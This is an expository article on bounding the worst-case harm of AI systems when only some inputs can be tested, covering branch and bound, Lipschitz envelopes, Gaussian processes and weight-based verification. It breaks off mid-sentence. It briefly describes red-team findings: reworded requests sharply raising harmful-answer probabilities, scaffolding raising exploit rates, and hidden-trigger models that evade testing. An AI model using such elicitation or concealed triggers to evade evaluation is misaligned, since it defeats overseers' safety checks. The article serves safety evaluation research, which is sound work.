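# Upper Bounds on the Worst-Case Harm of an AI System from Incomplete Evaluation

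## What it means to bound the worst case without testing everything

An AI system takes an input and returns an output, and some outputs cause harm. A large language model, for instance, takes a text (the prompt) and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before a release, developers and outside evaluators run the system on a sample of inputs and record the outputs. Other inputs could produce worse results than any in the sample, but whoever decides on the release usually wants to know that no input the system could receive will produce harm above some level. Optimisation, statistics and the formal verification of software all supply methods for getting from the sample to such a bound, and each method requires assumptions or information beyond the test results.

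### The harm function and the worst case

Write $X$ for the set of inputs under consideration and $h$ for the harm function, the rule that gives each input a harm score. The worst-case harm is

$$h^* = \sup_{x \in X} h(x),$$

where the supremum is the smallest number that no value of $h$ exceeds. For a finite set, such as all prompts up to a certain length, the supremum is just the largest value. The more careful word matters only for infinite sets, where $h$ may come ever closer to a value without reaching it.

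A bound is meaningful only when both $X$ and $h$ are specified. $X$ might be all prompts of 50 tokens, or all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. $h$ might be a score from 0 to 10 from a judge (the classifier, model or person that assesses the output), or simply 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Most language models sample their outputs, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. In that case, $h$ can score each pair of input and output, or score each input by its chance of producing a harmful output.

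The judge is part of $h$. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked models how to make an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, including acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Any bound that uses this judge bounds the appearance of those names, and readers have to decide separately how relevant that is to explosives.

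Suppose an evaluator has run inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the worst harm found is $m = \max_i h(x_i)$. An upper bound is a number $U$ with $h^* \le U$, so the worst case satisfies $m \le h^* \le U$, and the gap is $U - m$. Optimisation researchers have long studied this setting. *Stochastic Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization* (Valko, Carpentier and Munos, 2013) addresses how to find the highest value of an unknown function when each evaluation takes substantial resources and only $n$ are allowed. It grades an algorithm by how far the value at the point it returns falls short of the true supremum. An evaluator cannot compute that shortfall, because $h^*$ is unknown, but can compute the gap, which is always at least as large as the shortfall.

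Running every input would close the gap completely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 50 tokens, each of the 50 positions can hold any of $10^5$ tokens, which makes

$$(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$$

prompts. A computer cluster that ran a billion prompts a second would get through about $3 \times 10^{16}$ in a year and would need some $3 \times 10^{233}$ years for the lot. Throwing out the gibberish doesn't rescue the plan: if only one prompt in $10^{100}$ made sense, $10^{150}$ would remain. And 50 tokens is a short paragraph, where many current systems accept prompts thousands of times longer. Sampled outputs make things worse again. The number of possible answers to one fixed prompt is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the answer's length, and Nazeri and colleagues let answers run to 128 tokens. With the same vocabulary of 100,000, that comes to $10^{640}$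 possible answers to a single question.

### Attacks give lower bounds, safety needs upper bounds

Suppose a red team, people whose job is to attack the system before others do, finds a prompt that scores 6. Then $h^* \ge 6$, whatever the other prompts score. If the team works for another month and finds nothing above 6, it has still proved only that $h^* \ge 6$.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument about capabilities, with an example that shows how large the error can be. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error). Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.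 GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the lesson applies to other models. In the terms above, Naptime enlarged the set of inputs $X$ to include a way of working with tools that the original testers had not considered, so even a true upper bound over the original set would not have covered it.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities as long as evaluators judge capabilities by observed behaviour. For human misuse of an existing model, they do accept that a failed search for dangerous uses could count as evidence if the evaluators were better at finding such uses than any attacker, but they think current evaluations do not meet this condition. Even if the condition were met, the test results would yield an upper limit only when combined with a premise about the world, that attackers are no better than the evaluators at finding dangerous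 uses.

For safety, the useful statement is $h^* \le U$, with $U$ below the level of harm the developer will tolerate. Researchers in optimisation compute the same quantity and call it an optimistic bound. The name goes back to the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) sets out the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which means acting as if the world were the most favourable one that is reasonably compatible with the observations. In practice, the gambler takes each machine's average payout, adds a margin that shrinks the more that machine is played, and plays the machine with the highest total. The highest value still possible is the optimistic one here because the gambler wants high payouts. When the same calculation is applied to harm, it gives the highest harm still possible after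 the tests, which a safety engineer would call the pessimistic figure.

(Signs can confuse here too. Much of the literature on verifying neural networks minimises a safety margin instead of maximising a harm, so that its lower bounds correspond to upper bounds on harm.)

### Branch and bound

In 1960 Ailsa Land and Alison Doig devised what is now called branch and bound, a way to find a maximum without checking every candidate. A small example shows nearly all of how it works.

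Suppose an evaluator sorts the inputs into three groups, A, B and C, and can show that no input in A scores above 9, none in B above 5 and none in C above 3. The evaluator has also run a few hundred inputs, and the worst scored 6. No input in B or C can score that high, so the worst case is in A and scores between 6 and 9.

Next the evaluator splits A into two parts and repeats the argument on each, getting an upper bound of 7 for one part and 4 for the other. The evaluator sets aside the part with bound 4, as with B and C. The worst case over all inputs is now at least 6, because one input scored 6, and at most 7, because no group has a higher upper bound. The three groups together might hold $10^{250}$ prompts, of which the evaluator has run a few hundred.

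The input that scored 6 must be in the group with bound 7, because every other group has a bound below 6. If it had been in B, the bound of 5 would have been false, and the evaluator would have had to distrust the argument behind the other bounds too. A single test can refute an upper bound, but no number of passed tests can confirm it.

In general the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute an upper bound for each group, and run some inputs to get the worst harm found, $m$.
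2. Discard every group whose upper bound is no higher than $m$.
3. Take the remaining group with the highest upper bound, split it, and compute an upper bound for each part.
4. Set the overall upper bound $U$ to the highest bound among the remaining groups, or to $m$ if no group remains.
5. Stop if $U$ falls below the tolerable level (the system passes) or if some test exceeds that level (it fails). Otherwise go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, and report both $m$ and $U$.

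Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe the version of this loop that checks neural networks. The worst of the parts' bounds is a valid bound for the whole, and the search ends when that bound clears the threshold or when it finds an input that violates the property. They use this method because testing on held-out examples is not enough when the requirement covers every point in a region, such as every slight alteration of an image that a self-driving car might see.

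Step 3 starts with the group that has the highest bound because $U$ cannot fall until that bound does. *Efficiently Discovering Locally Exceptional yet Globally Representative Subgroups* (2017), a data-mining paper, uses the same order and saves time by letting the user pick a fraction $\alpha$. The search then discards more groups but guarantees only that the highest value found is at least $\alpha$ times the true highest. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a worst harm found of 6, the true worst case is at most $6/0.8 = 7.5$. An evaluator who tolerates harm up to 8 could stop there.

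The example depends on the bounds of 9, 5 and 3, which did not come from the tests. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) explains that any admissible point gives a valid bound on one side of the gap, while the other side needs a bounding algorithm. Usually that algorithm solves a relaxation, an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large as that of the original. *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (2017) uses a very simple relaxation. The quantity of interest is a product of two factors, one of which never exceeds 1, so the other factor alone is never smaller than the product. A similar relaxation works for harm. If the harm score is the severity of an output times the probability that the model produces it, then severity alone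 is an upper bound, and it can be computed without knowing the probability. The bound is loose wherever severe outputs are very unlikely.

Loose bounds slow the search. *Scaling Optimization Over Uncertainty via Compilation* (2025) describes the extreme case for a problem made of yes-or-no choices, where the bounds never rule anything out, the search visits every combination, and each further choice doubles the number of combinations. An evaluator who knows only that the judge's scale stops at 10 has a bound of 10 for every group, so they discard nothing and must enumerate all $10^{250}$ prompts. A false bound does more damage than a loose one. If B contains an input that scores 8 and the argument for B's bound did not account for it, the evaluator discards B at step 2 and never returns to it, and the final report of "between 6 and 7" is wrong.

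### Why tests alone bound nothing

Could a cleverer evaluator get the upper bounds from the tests themselves? The answer is no, and the proof takes a few lines.

Suppose the evaluator has run $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and uses a procedure that turns the results into an upper bound $U$ lower than the top of the scale. Let $z$ be any input the evaluator has not run, and let $g$ be a harm function that equals $h$ everywhere except at $z$, where it takes the top value of the scale. Every test gives the same result under $g$ as under $h$, and the procedure uses only the results, so it returns the same $U$. But the worst case under $g$ is the top of the scale, so $U$ is a false bound for $g$. The evaluator cannot tell from the results whether the system's harm function is $h$ or $g$. The only bound that is safe for both is the top of the scale, which can be given without any testing.

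Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. If two systems differ only on one input $z$, their results agree until $z$ is tested, so the evaluator chooses the same tests for both. Choosing at random hardly helps either, because a billion random prompts out of $10^{250}$ include a particular $z$ with probability at most $10^{-241}$.

Some real systems behave much like $g$, a function with one extreme spike. A model with a hidden trigger, for example, behaves well until one particular phrase appears, and there are proofs about how hard such triggers can be to detect. Ordinary systems may have no such spike, but that is an assumption about the shape of $h$ that goes beyond anything the tests observed. If the assumption is stated precisely, an upper bound can follow from it.

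Valko and colleagues write down one such claim. In the notation used here, with $x^*$ for an input that attains the worst case, they assume

$$h(x^*) - h(x) \le \ell(x, x^*) \quad \text{for all } x \in X,$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart two inputs are. That is, harm does not fall away from its peak faster than $\ell$ allows. Now suppose a tested input scores 6 and every other input in its group lies within distance 1 of it. If the peak is in that group, its height is at most 7, and the assumption has ruled out the lone spike at $z$. Their algorithm needs only that some suitable $\ell$ exists and works without being told which. This is a real achievement for finding high values, but it is less use for certifying that there are none. An evaluator who does not know $\ell$ cannot do the sum $6 + 1$.

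Other assumptions concern the system's aims rather than its smoothness. *The limits of predicting agents from behaviour* shows that if an AI system is competent and chooses optimally, what it did in one environment partly determines what it will do in a new one. Without that assumption, the observations would not limit what the system might do in the new environment.

So every useful upper bound from testing combines test results with an assumption. The proof doesn't apply to methods that analyse a network's weights (the numbers set by training), because they use information that no test contains. But these methods rely on assumptions too, such as that the formula they check captures the harm in question. The assumption is the first thing to examine in any upper bound.

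### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Reports on AI safety use phrases like "the risk of harmful output" for at least four different quantities. A small example shows how they differ. A service can receive a million different prompts, which its users send equally often. One prompt produces a harmful output one time in five, and the others never do.

The maximum over all inputs is the $h^*$ defined earlier. If each output is judged either harmful or harmless, this maximum is "harmful" because a harmful output is possible, no matter how rarely anyone sends the prompt that produces it.

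The elicitation probability $p(x)$ is the probability that the model's sampled answer to a fixed prompt $x$ is harmful. It equals 0.2 for the bad prompt and 0 for every other prompt. Nazeri and colleagues bound this probability, but their result for one prompt gives no information about other prompts. They leave distributions of prompts to future work.

The harm rate averages over the prompts that people send. If $D$ is the deployment distribution, the rate is $r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)]$, which here is $0.2/1{,}000{,}000$, or one harmful output in five million uses. The rate changes when the users change, even if the model stays the same. An attacker who knows the bad prompt and sends it ten times gets at least one harmful output with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 89%.

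The worst of $n$ future queries is the highest harm that will occur in the next $n$ uses. It is random, so one can only ask how likely it is to exceed a given level. If uses are independent and each has probability $r$ of producing a harmful output (the harm rate), the chance of at least one harmful output in $n$ uses is $1 - (1-r)^n$. Even a harm rate of two in ten million makes this chance about 86% over ten million uses. As $n$ grows, the worst of $n$ climbs towards the maximum harm over everything users might send. For a company that answers a hundred million queries a day, the worst query of the day is therefore much closer to that maximum than the harm rate suggests.

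The usual mistake is for later readers to treat a tiny measured harm rate as a limit on the worst case. In the example, an evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of never sending the bad one.

### Sound bounds, confidence levels and forecasts

Two people can state the same number for the same quantity and still be making different claims, because they may have different kinds of support for it.

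A sound bound is never on the wrong side of the true value, as long as its assumptions hold. Nazeri and colleagues get sound lower bounds on the elicitation probability $p(x)$ by treating all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. They search the tree for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. Each of these probabilities is part of $p(x)$, so the sum cannot exceed it, however many harmful answers the search misses. A sound bound can still be too loose to be useful, such as an upper bound of 10 on a scale that ends at 10.

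A bound at a confidence level can fail even when all its assumptions are true. If a thousand evaluators each ran a fresh evaluation at 95% confidence, we would expect up to about fifty of them to get a false bound, and they would have no way to tell. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the system being tested is safe. Random testing gives bounds of this kind, even from a run with no harmful output. In one experiment on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, Nazeri and colleagues generated 1,000 tokens of answers by ordinary sampling and saw nothing harmful, which gave an upper bound of 0.264 on the elicitation probability at 95% confidence. Their tree search, with the same budget, gave a sound lower bound of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The two bounds are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, and only the upper one can be false because of an unlucky sample.

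A forecast is an estimate of something nobody has sampled or derived, and it has no guaranteed error rate. Barnett and Thiergart give a borderline example. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test, we can statistically infer a similar figure for other questions from the same set. Real attacks do not come from that set, so predicting that the model will succeed at 60% of them is a forecast, which relies on the hope that the test resembles the real world. Forecasts can be well made and have good track records, and a careful one may be more informative to a developer than a sound bound set at the maximum possible harm. It is still a forecast even if someone later calls it a "bound" in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe).

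The main methods differ in what the evaluator must have access to, which quantity they limit and what they take for granted.

| Method | Access required | Target | Kind of claim | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how sharply harm changes between inputs | Run chosen inputs and read the scores | Maximum over a stated set | Sound if scores are exact; at a confidence level if they are noisy | The limit is known and holds everywhere it matters |
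| Relaxation, with or without branch and bound | The network's weights | Maximum over a stated set | Sound | The formula captures the harm, and the network analysed is the one in use |
| Random testing | Draw inputs or outputs at random and judge them | Harm rate, or elicitation probability of one prompt | At a confidence level | Draws are independent, and test and deployment distributions match |
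| Estimation of very rare harms | Many samples, often with the model's output probabilities | Elicitation probability, harm rate or worst of $n$ future queries | Usually a forecast | The pattern in the observed cases continues into the unobserved ones |
| Unsuccessful attack | Run chosen inputs; weights help | Maximum over what attackers can find | Forecast | Real attackers are no better than the testers |
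| Limit enforced while the system runs | Control over what leaves the deployed system | Harm that gets past the limit, for any input | Sound or at a confidence level | The limiter works, and harm has no other way out |

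## Bounds from a limit on how sharply harm can change between inputs

Testing one input gives information about nearby inputs only if there is a limit on how much harm can differ between them. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) mentions an example from nuclear engineering. A computer model returns a multiplication factor for each set of conditions, and a higher factor means a greater hazard. A safety authority may want a guarantee about the highest factor under any conditions, but each run of the model covers only one set. If a slight change in conditions can change the factor by at most a known amount, a finite number of runs is enough to provide that guarantee.

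### The upper envelope

Treat the inputs as points with a distance $\|x-y\|$ between them. The harm function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$|h(x)-h(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x,y \in X,$$

so $L$ is the steepest rate at which harm can rise or fall. Strictly speaking, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which this holds. An evaluator can use any larger value and gets a looser bound.

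Each test now limits harm everywhere. If input $x_i$ scored $h(x_i)$, then no input $x$ can score above $h(x_i) + L\|x-x_i\|$. These limits all hold at once, so at each $x$ the lowest of them applies:

$$\bar h(x) = \min_{i}\,\{\,h(x_i) + L\,\|x-x_i\|\,\}.$$

This function is the upper envelope, and its highest value is an upper bound $U$ on the worst case, because every harm function that fits the tests and satisfies the limit lies on or below it. The envelope also fits the tests and satisfies the limit, so the evaluator can't rule out that it is the true harm function, and can't lower $U$ without another test or assumption.

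Take inputs between 0 and 1, with $L = 10$ and three tests: harm 1 at input 0, harm 2 at 0.5 and harm 1 at 1. Going right from 0, the limit is $1 + 10x$. Going left from 0.5, it is $2 + 10(0.5 - x)$. The two lines cross at $x = 0.3$, at a height of 4. By symmetry the right half has an equal peak at 0.7. So the worst case is between 2 and 4. For any two neighbouring tests $a < b$ the peak between them has height

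$$\frac{h(a)+h(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2},$$

the average of the two results plus a term for the width of the untested stretch.

### Testing where the envelope is highest

Piyavskii and Shubert each published the natural way to continue in 1972.

1. Run a first input.
2. Compute the envelope from all the results so far.
3. Find the input where the envelope is highest. Its height there is $U$.
4. If $U$ exceeds the worst harm found, $m$, by no more than a chosen margin $e$, stop and report both.
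5. Otherwise run that input and go back to step 2.

In the example, the algorithm tests the inputs 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose both score 2.2. The new peak is $1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1$ between 0 and 0.3, and $2.1 + 1 = 3.1$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The right half is the same, so the bound falls from 4 to 3.1 and the gap from 2 to 0.9. If the input at 0.3 had scored 4 instead, the worst harm found would have equaled the upper bound, so the worst-case harm would be exactly 4. A score of 5 would have shown that $L = 10$ was too low.

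Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, explain why this order of testing reduces the number of tests needed. If the harm at a tested input is $\Delta$ below the true worst case, the algorithm never again tests an input within a distance $\Delta/L$ of it, so it runs few tests in regions of low harm.

The evaluator can also relax two conditions. First, the limit only has to cover how fast harm falls with distance from one worst input, as Valko and colleagues assume, and harm can jump between other inputs. Second, the scores can be inexact. If each is off by at most $\alpha$, the evaluator adds $\alpha$ to the envelope. Random errors of unlimited size require more tests, because the evaluator has to repeat each test and average the results. In the analysis by Bouttier and colleagues, this multiplies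 the number of tests by roughly $1/e^2$ for a margin of $e$, or a hundredfold when $e = 0.1$, and the bound then holds only at a confidence level. The evaluator usually faces such random errors when testing a language model that samples its answers.

### The number of tests grows exponentially with dimension

Suppose $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe each input, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one of the numbers. Divide this cube into smaller cubes of side $1/k$ and test the centre of each. Every input is then within $1/(2k)$ of a test, so the worst case exceeds the worst harm found by at most $L/(2k)$. To bring this down to $e$, the evaluator needs $k = L/(2e)$ and therefore

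$$k^d = \left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^d$$

tests. For $L = 10$ and $e = 0.5$, that makes $10^d$. Three dimensions take a thousand tests and fifty take $10^{50}$.

Placing tests more cleverly doesn't reduce the number needed if every test returns the same score. Each test then rules out a bump of height $e$ only within a distance $e/L$, a region that is a cube of volume $(2e/L)^d$. The whole space has volume 1, so covering it takes at least $(L/2e)^d$ tests, the same number as before. A system that is equally harmless everywhere therefore takes the most tests to certify, even though the first test already found its maximum harm.

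Bachoc and colleagues work out the cost for harm functions of any shape. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of tests is

$$\int_X \frac{dx}{(h^* - h(x) + e)^d}.$$

An input adds more to this integral the closer its harm is to the worst case. The result holds for every algorithm that certifies its answer, even one whose designer already knows $h$ exactly, provided the algorithm's $L$ is larger than the true constant. Proving that a value is the maximum takes more evaluations than finding it.

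An evaluator can sometimes use far fewer tests by accepting a wide gap, as long as $U$ is no higher than the tolerable level. With $L = 10$, one test at the centre of the cube that scores 1 gives an upper bound of 6, whatever the dimension. If the tolerable level is 6, that test is enough. If it is 2, the evaluator needs $5^d$ tests by the same calculation. But a fixed $L$ of 10 becomes a stronger assumption as $d$ grows, because it limits the effect of changing all $d$ numbers together. If each number can add to harm separately at a rate of 10, the constant for this distance is $10d$.

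### Searching without knowing L

Evaluators rarely know $L$. An underestimate can make the bound false. According to *Dynamic Data Structures for a Direct*, an overestimate keeps the method valid but slows it down. In ten dimensions, doubling $L$ multiplies the number of grid tests by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

Several algorithms keep the optimistic strategy without needing $L$. Munos's *Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness* starts with one that still needs it, Deterministic Optimistic Optimization (DOO). DOO is a form of branch and bound in which the groups are boxes. The upper bound for each box is the score at its centre plus the most that harm could rise between the centre and the edge. Bachoc and colleagues' version also outputs the gap after each test as a certificate. DOO's bounds are looser than the envelope because each box uses only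 its own test, but they take far less computation.

DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles") works when $L$ is unknown. In each round it splits every box that would have the highest bound for at least one value of $L$. A large $L$ favors large boxes and a small $L$ favors boxes with high scores, so the search divides its effort between unexplored regions and promising ones. Researchers have proved that DIRECT converges to the maximum as the number of tests goes to infinity, but Munos knew of no result for a finite number of tests.

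Munos's own method, Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization (SOO), works in rounds. In each round it goes through the box sizes from largest to smallest. At each size it splits the highest-scoring box only if that box's score is at least as high as the scores of all the larger boxes already split in that round. Munos proves that SOO finds high values almost as fast as DOO would with the best possible knowledge of the function's smoothness. If the function falls away from its peak like some unknown power of the distance, the gap between the highest value found and the true maximum can shrink roughly like $2^{-c\sqrt{n}}$ after $n$ splits.

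The constant $c$ depends on the unknown smoothness, so SOO gives the evaluator no upper bound, and neither does the related algorithm of Valko and colleagues. Bouttier and colleagues show that, without numerical information about smoothness, no algorithm given a margin $e$ can stop by itself and guarantee that it has come within $e$ of the maximum, because a narrow enough spike can always fit between the tests.

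### Why an estimated L is too small

The obvious repair is to estimate $L$ from the tests, by taking the steepest slope between any two of them:

$$\hat L = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{|h(x_i)-h(x_j)|}{\|x_i-x_j\|}.$$

In the example, the first three tests give $\hat L = 2$. The envelope for $L = 2$ never rises above 2, so the evaluator would conclude that the worst case is exactly 2, but the next test returns 2.2. Across all five tests, the steepest slope is between inputs 0 and 0.3, where harm rises from 1 to 2.2. This gives $\hat L = 4$ and a new bound of 2.5. If the true limit is 10, harm could still reach 3.1.

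$\hat L$ is a lower bound on $L$ because the steepest slope among tested pairs can't exceed the steepest slope among all pairs. The worst harm found is a lower bound on the worst case for the same reason. Adding a safety factor helps only if the evaluator has some reason to think the factor is large enough. Bouttier and colleagues describe two published methods with guarantees, but each depends on another unknown. One requires a limit on the function's second derivatives. The other's guarantee becomes meaningless if random pairs of tests are too unlikely to show a slope near the steepest.

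In 2018, Ian Goodfellow criticized the CLEVER score, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues had proposed as an estimate of the smallest change to an image that could alter its classification. Their method samples many batches of points around the image, records the steepest gradient in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these records to estimate the steepest gradient anywhere nearby. Goodfellow objected that the score only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee it. The estimate can fail because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't reveal the changes that would fool it. For instance, if a network first rounds its input to discrete levels, the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, but the output jumps where the input crosses from one level to the next, so the score makes a fragile network look robust.

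### Gaussian processes

A softer assumption treats the harm function as a random draw from a family of mostly smooth functions. In a Gaussian process, the evaluator chooses a rule for how strongly the scores of two inputs are correlated, given the distance between them. After the tests, the score of each untested input $x$ has a normal distribution with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that the evaluator can calculate. The standard deviation is small near a test and grows with distance. The upper confidence bound is

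$$u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x),$$

and the next test goes where $u$ is highest. Valko and colleagues list this procedure among the optimistic methods.

How large must $\beta$ be? For one input, the chance that harm exceeds $u(x)$ is at most $\tfrac12 e^{-\beta^2/2}$. For $N$ inputs, the chance that any of them does is at most $N$ times as large. To keep this below $\delta$, it suffices to set

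$$\beta = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{N}{2\delta}}.$$

For the $10^{250}$ prompts of 50 tokens and a 5% chance of error, $\beta$ is about 34. That is enough standard deviations to cover so many untested prompts mainly because harm is assumed to follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. The bound may still be useless, because if $\sigma$ is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the bound is above the top of the scale.

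The 5% is a probability under the evaluator's model of how harm functions arise, not the share of real evaluations in which the bound would fail. *Bayesian Multi-Scale Optimistic Optimization* (2014) contrasts this model with the assumption behind DOO and SOO, which concerns only how fast the function falls away from its maximum. A harm function with one isolated spike has next to no probability under a smooth Gaussian process, so the bound wouldn't account for the spike until a test landed on it. Evaluators usually fit the correlation rule to the same test results, which leads to the same problem as using an estimated $L$.

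### Maximising over every function that fits

The envelope is a special case of a more general bound. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all harm functions that the evaluator considers possible before testing. The bound is then

$$U = \sup\,\{\,\sup_{x \in X} g(x) \;:\; g \in \mathcal{A},\ g(x_i) = h(x_i) \text{ for every test } i\,\}.$$

If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every function on the scale, $U$ is the top of the scale unless every input has been tested. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, $U$ is the maximum of the envelope. If no function in $\mathcal{A}$ fits the test results, the results contradict the assumptions.

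*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) developed this idea to bound the probability of failure in engineering problems. It considers all the scenarios compatible with the stated assumptions and information, and computes the highest and lowest failure probability among them. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that the same information cannot give a better bound. In *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), each scenario consists of a function and a distribution over its inputs, both imperfectly known. An AI evaluator similarly has imperfect knowledge of the harm function and the deployment distribution.

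Such a search covers infinitely many distributions, but Owhadi and colleagues prove that under general conditions it reduces to a finite problem. For example, if harm is never negative and averages at most 0.1 over deployment, it can reach 5 in at most 2% of uses. The worst distribution puts 2% of uses at exactly 5 and the other 98% at 0. A computer can find it by considering only distributions concentrated on two points.

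Because $U$ is a maximum, a solver that stops early will report a number below $U$, and that number is not an upper bound. This problem affects even the Lipschitz envelope. Bouttier and colleagues note that finding the envelope's peak is related to a geometric problem whose difficulty grows exponentially with the dimension. The certified version of DOO avoids the problem by using looser boxes, and its running time after $n$ tests grows only as $n\log n$, not counting the tests themselves.

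### How far apart are two prompts?

For a language model, an evaluator has to choose a distance between prompts to define $L$. Counting the tokens that differ is simple, but it fails with a judge that only scores harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. If $L$ is below 1 per token, changing one token can never change the verdict. Changing one token at a time can turn any 50-token prompt into any other, so all 50-token prompts would have the same verdict. If $L$ is 1 or more, a harmless result on one prompt doesn't rule out harm on any other.

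A graded score such as the elicitation probability avoids this problem, and distance in meaning seems a more natural measure than a count of tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts that ask for the same thing have similar probabilities of producing a harmful answer. The study used Grok-3 to write 25 versions of each of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, in ordinary language with no attempt to break the safeguards. Grok-3 refused four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The study estimated the elicitation probability for each version by importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model being tested and corrects for the difference. A trained classifier judged whether the answers were harmful.

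The paper gives results for two randomly chosen requests, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and the other about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.14 |
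| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

The rewrite used for the first row asked for ways to "belittle" someone, and it raised the estimate for Phi-4 by a factor of 300 million. This factor is uncertain because picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that happen to be too high, and a figure like $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ is too small to check by ordinary sampling. The high figures are easier to check. When Angell and colleagues sampled normally from the rewrites with the highest estimates, they needed fewer samples to get harmful answers.

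How large $L$ must be depends on the scale. Measured as a change in probability, the Phi-4 jump on the first request is only 0.0015, which a modest Lipschitz limit would permit. But such a limit would not help an evaluator show that the probability stays below one in a million. On the xenophobia request, the change in probability is large. If one rewording counts as a distance of 1, the Qwen result requires $L$ to be at least about 0.45, so the envelope reaches 1 within three rewordings of a perfectly safe prompt.

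### Building the limit into the network

Developers can also train a network so that a known $L$ holds by construction, which removes the guesswork. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix can stretch distances by at most the matrix's largest singular value, so they limited that value after every training step. They also removed or rescaled the standard components that have no finite limit, among them the usual form of attention, which lets the network combine information from different tokens. A formula then combines the limits of the layers into one for the whole network. (Other methods calculate a limit from the weights of a network that already exists.)

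The approach works well on small networks. Two image classifiers with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 each reached about 45% accuracy, but the one with the lower bound stayed more accurate when the team altered the images to fool it. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

The loss of accuracy became severe at 145 million parameters, which is still tiny for a language model. With a bound of 10, the transformer predicted internet text with 21.2% accuracy, against 39.4% for an ordinary one. A looser version reached 36.5% with a bound of $10^{110}$. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. At that value, even if harm changed no faster than the network's outputs, a test that found no harm would put no limit on a harm score from 0 to 10 for inputs $10^{-263}$ or more away.

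The true constant may be far smaller than $10^{264}$, because the calculation assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, all in the same direction. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the network seems to operate far from its worst case. But an evaluator who replaces the proven constant with one that fits the observed behaviour is again estimating $L$ from samples.

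Even the bound of 10 allows a large change in output when a single token is replaced. It limits how fast the scores that the network assigns to possible next tokens can change with distance, measured between the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. Training keeps the size of each list to at most 1, so replacing one token can move the input by up to 2, and the Lipschitz bound then allows the scores to change by up to 20. A token's odds grow exponentially with its score, so a rise of 20 multiplies them by nearly 500 million, more than the jump that Angell and colleagues measured on Phi-4.

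## Bounds computed from the network's weights

A Lipschitz constant describes an entire network with one number, which can be too high to be useful if the network is large. An evaluator who has the weights can often get a tighter bound by taking a whole region of inputs and bounding the outputs it can produce at each layer in turn. The region is usually a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input number. The resulting bound holds for every input in the box, even though the evaluator runs none of them.

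### Interval arithmetic

Most of the networks in this section alternate between two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{relu}(t) = \max(t, 0)$.

Interval arithmetic carries a lowest and a highest possible value through both operations. If a unit computes $y = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then

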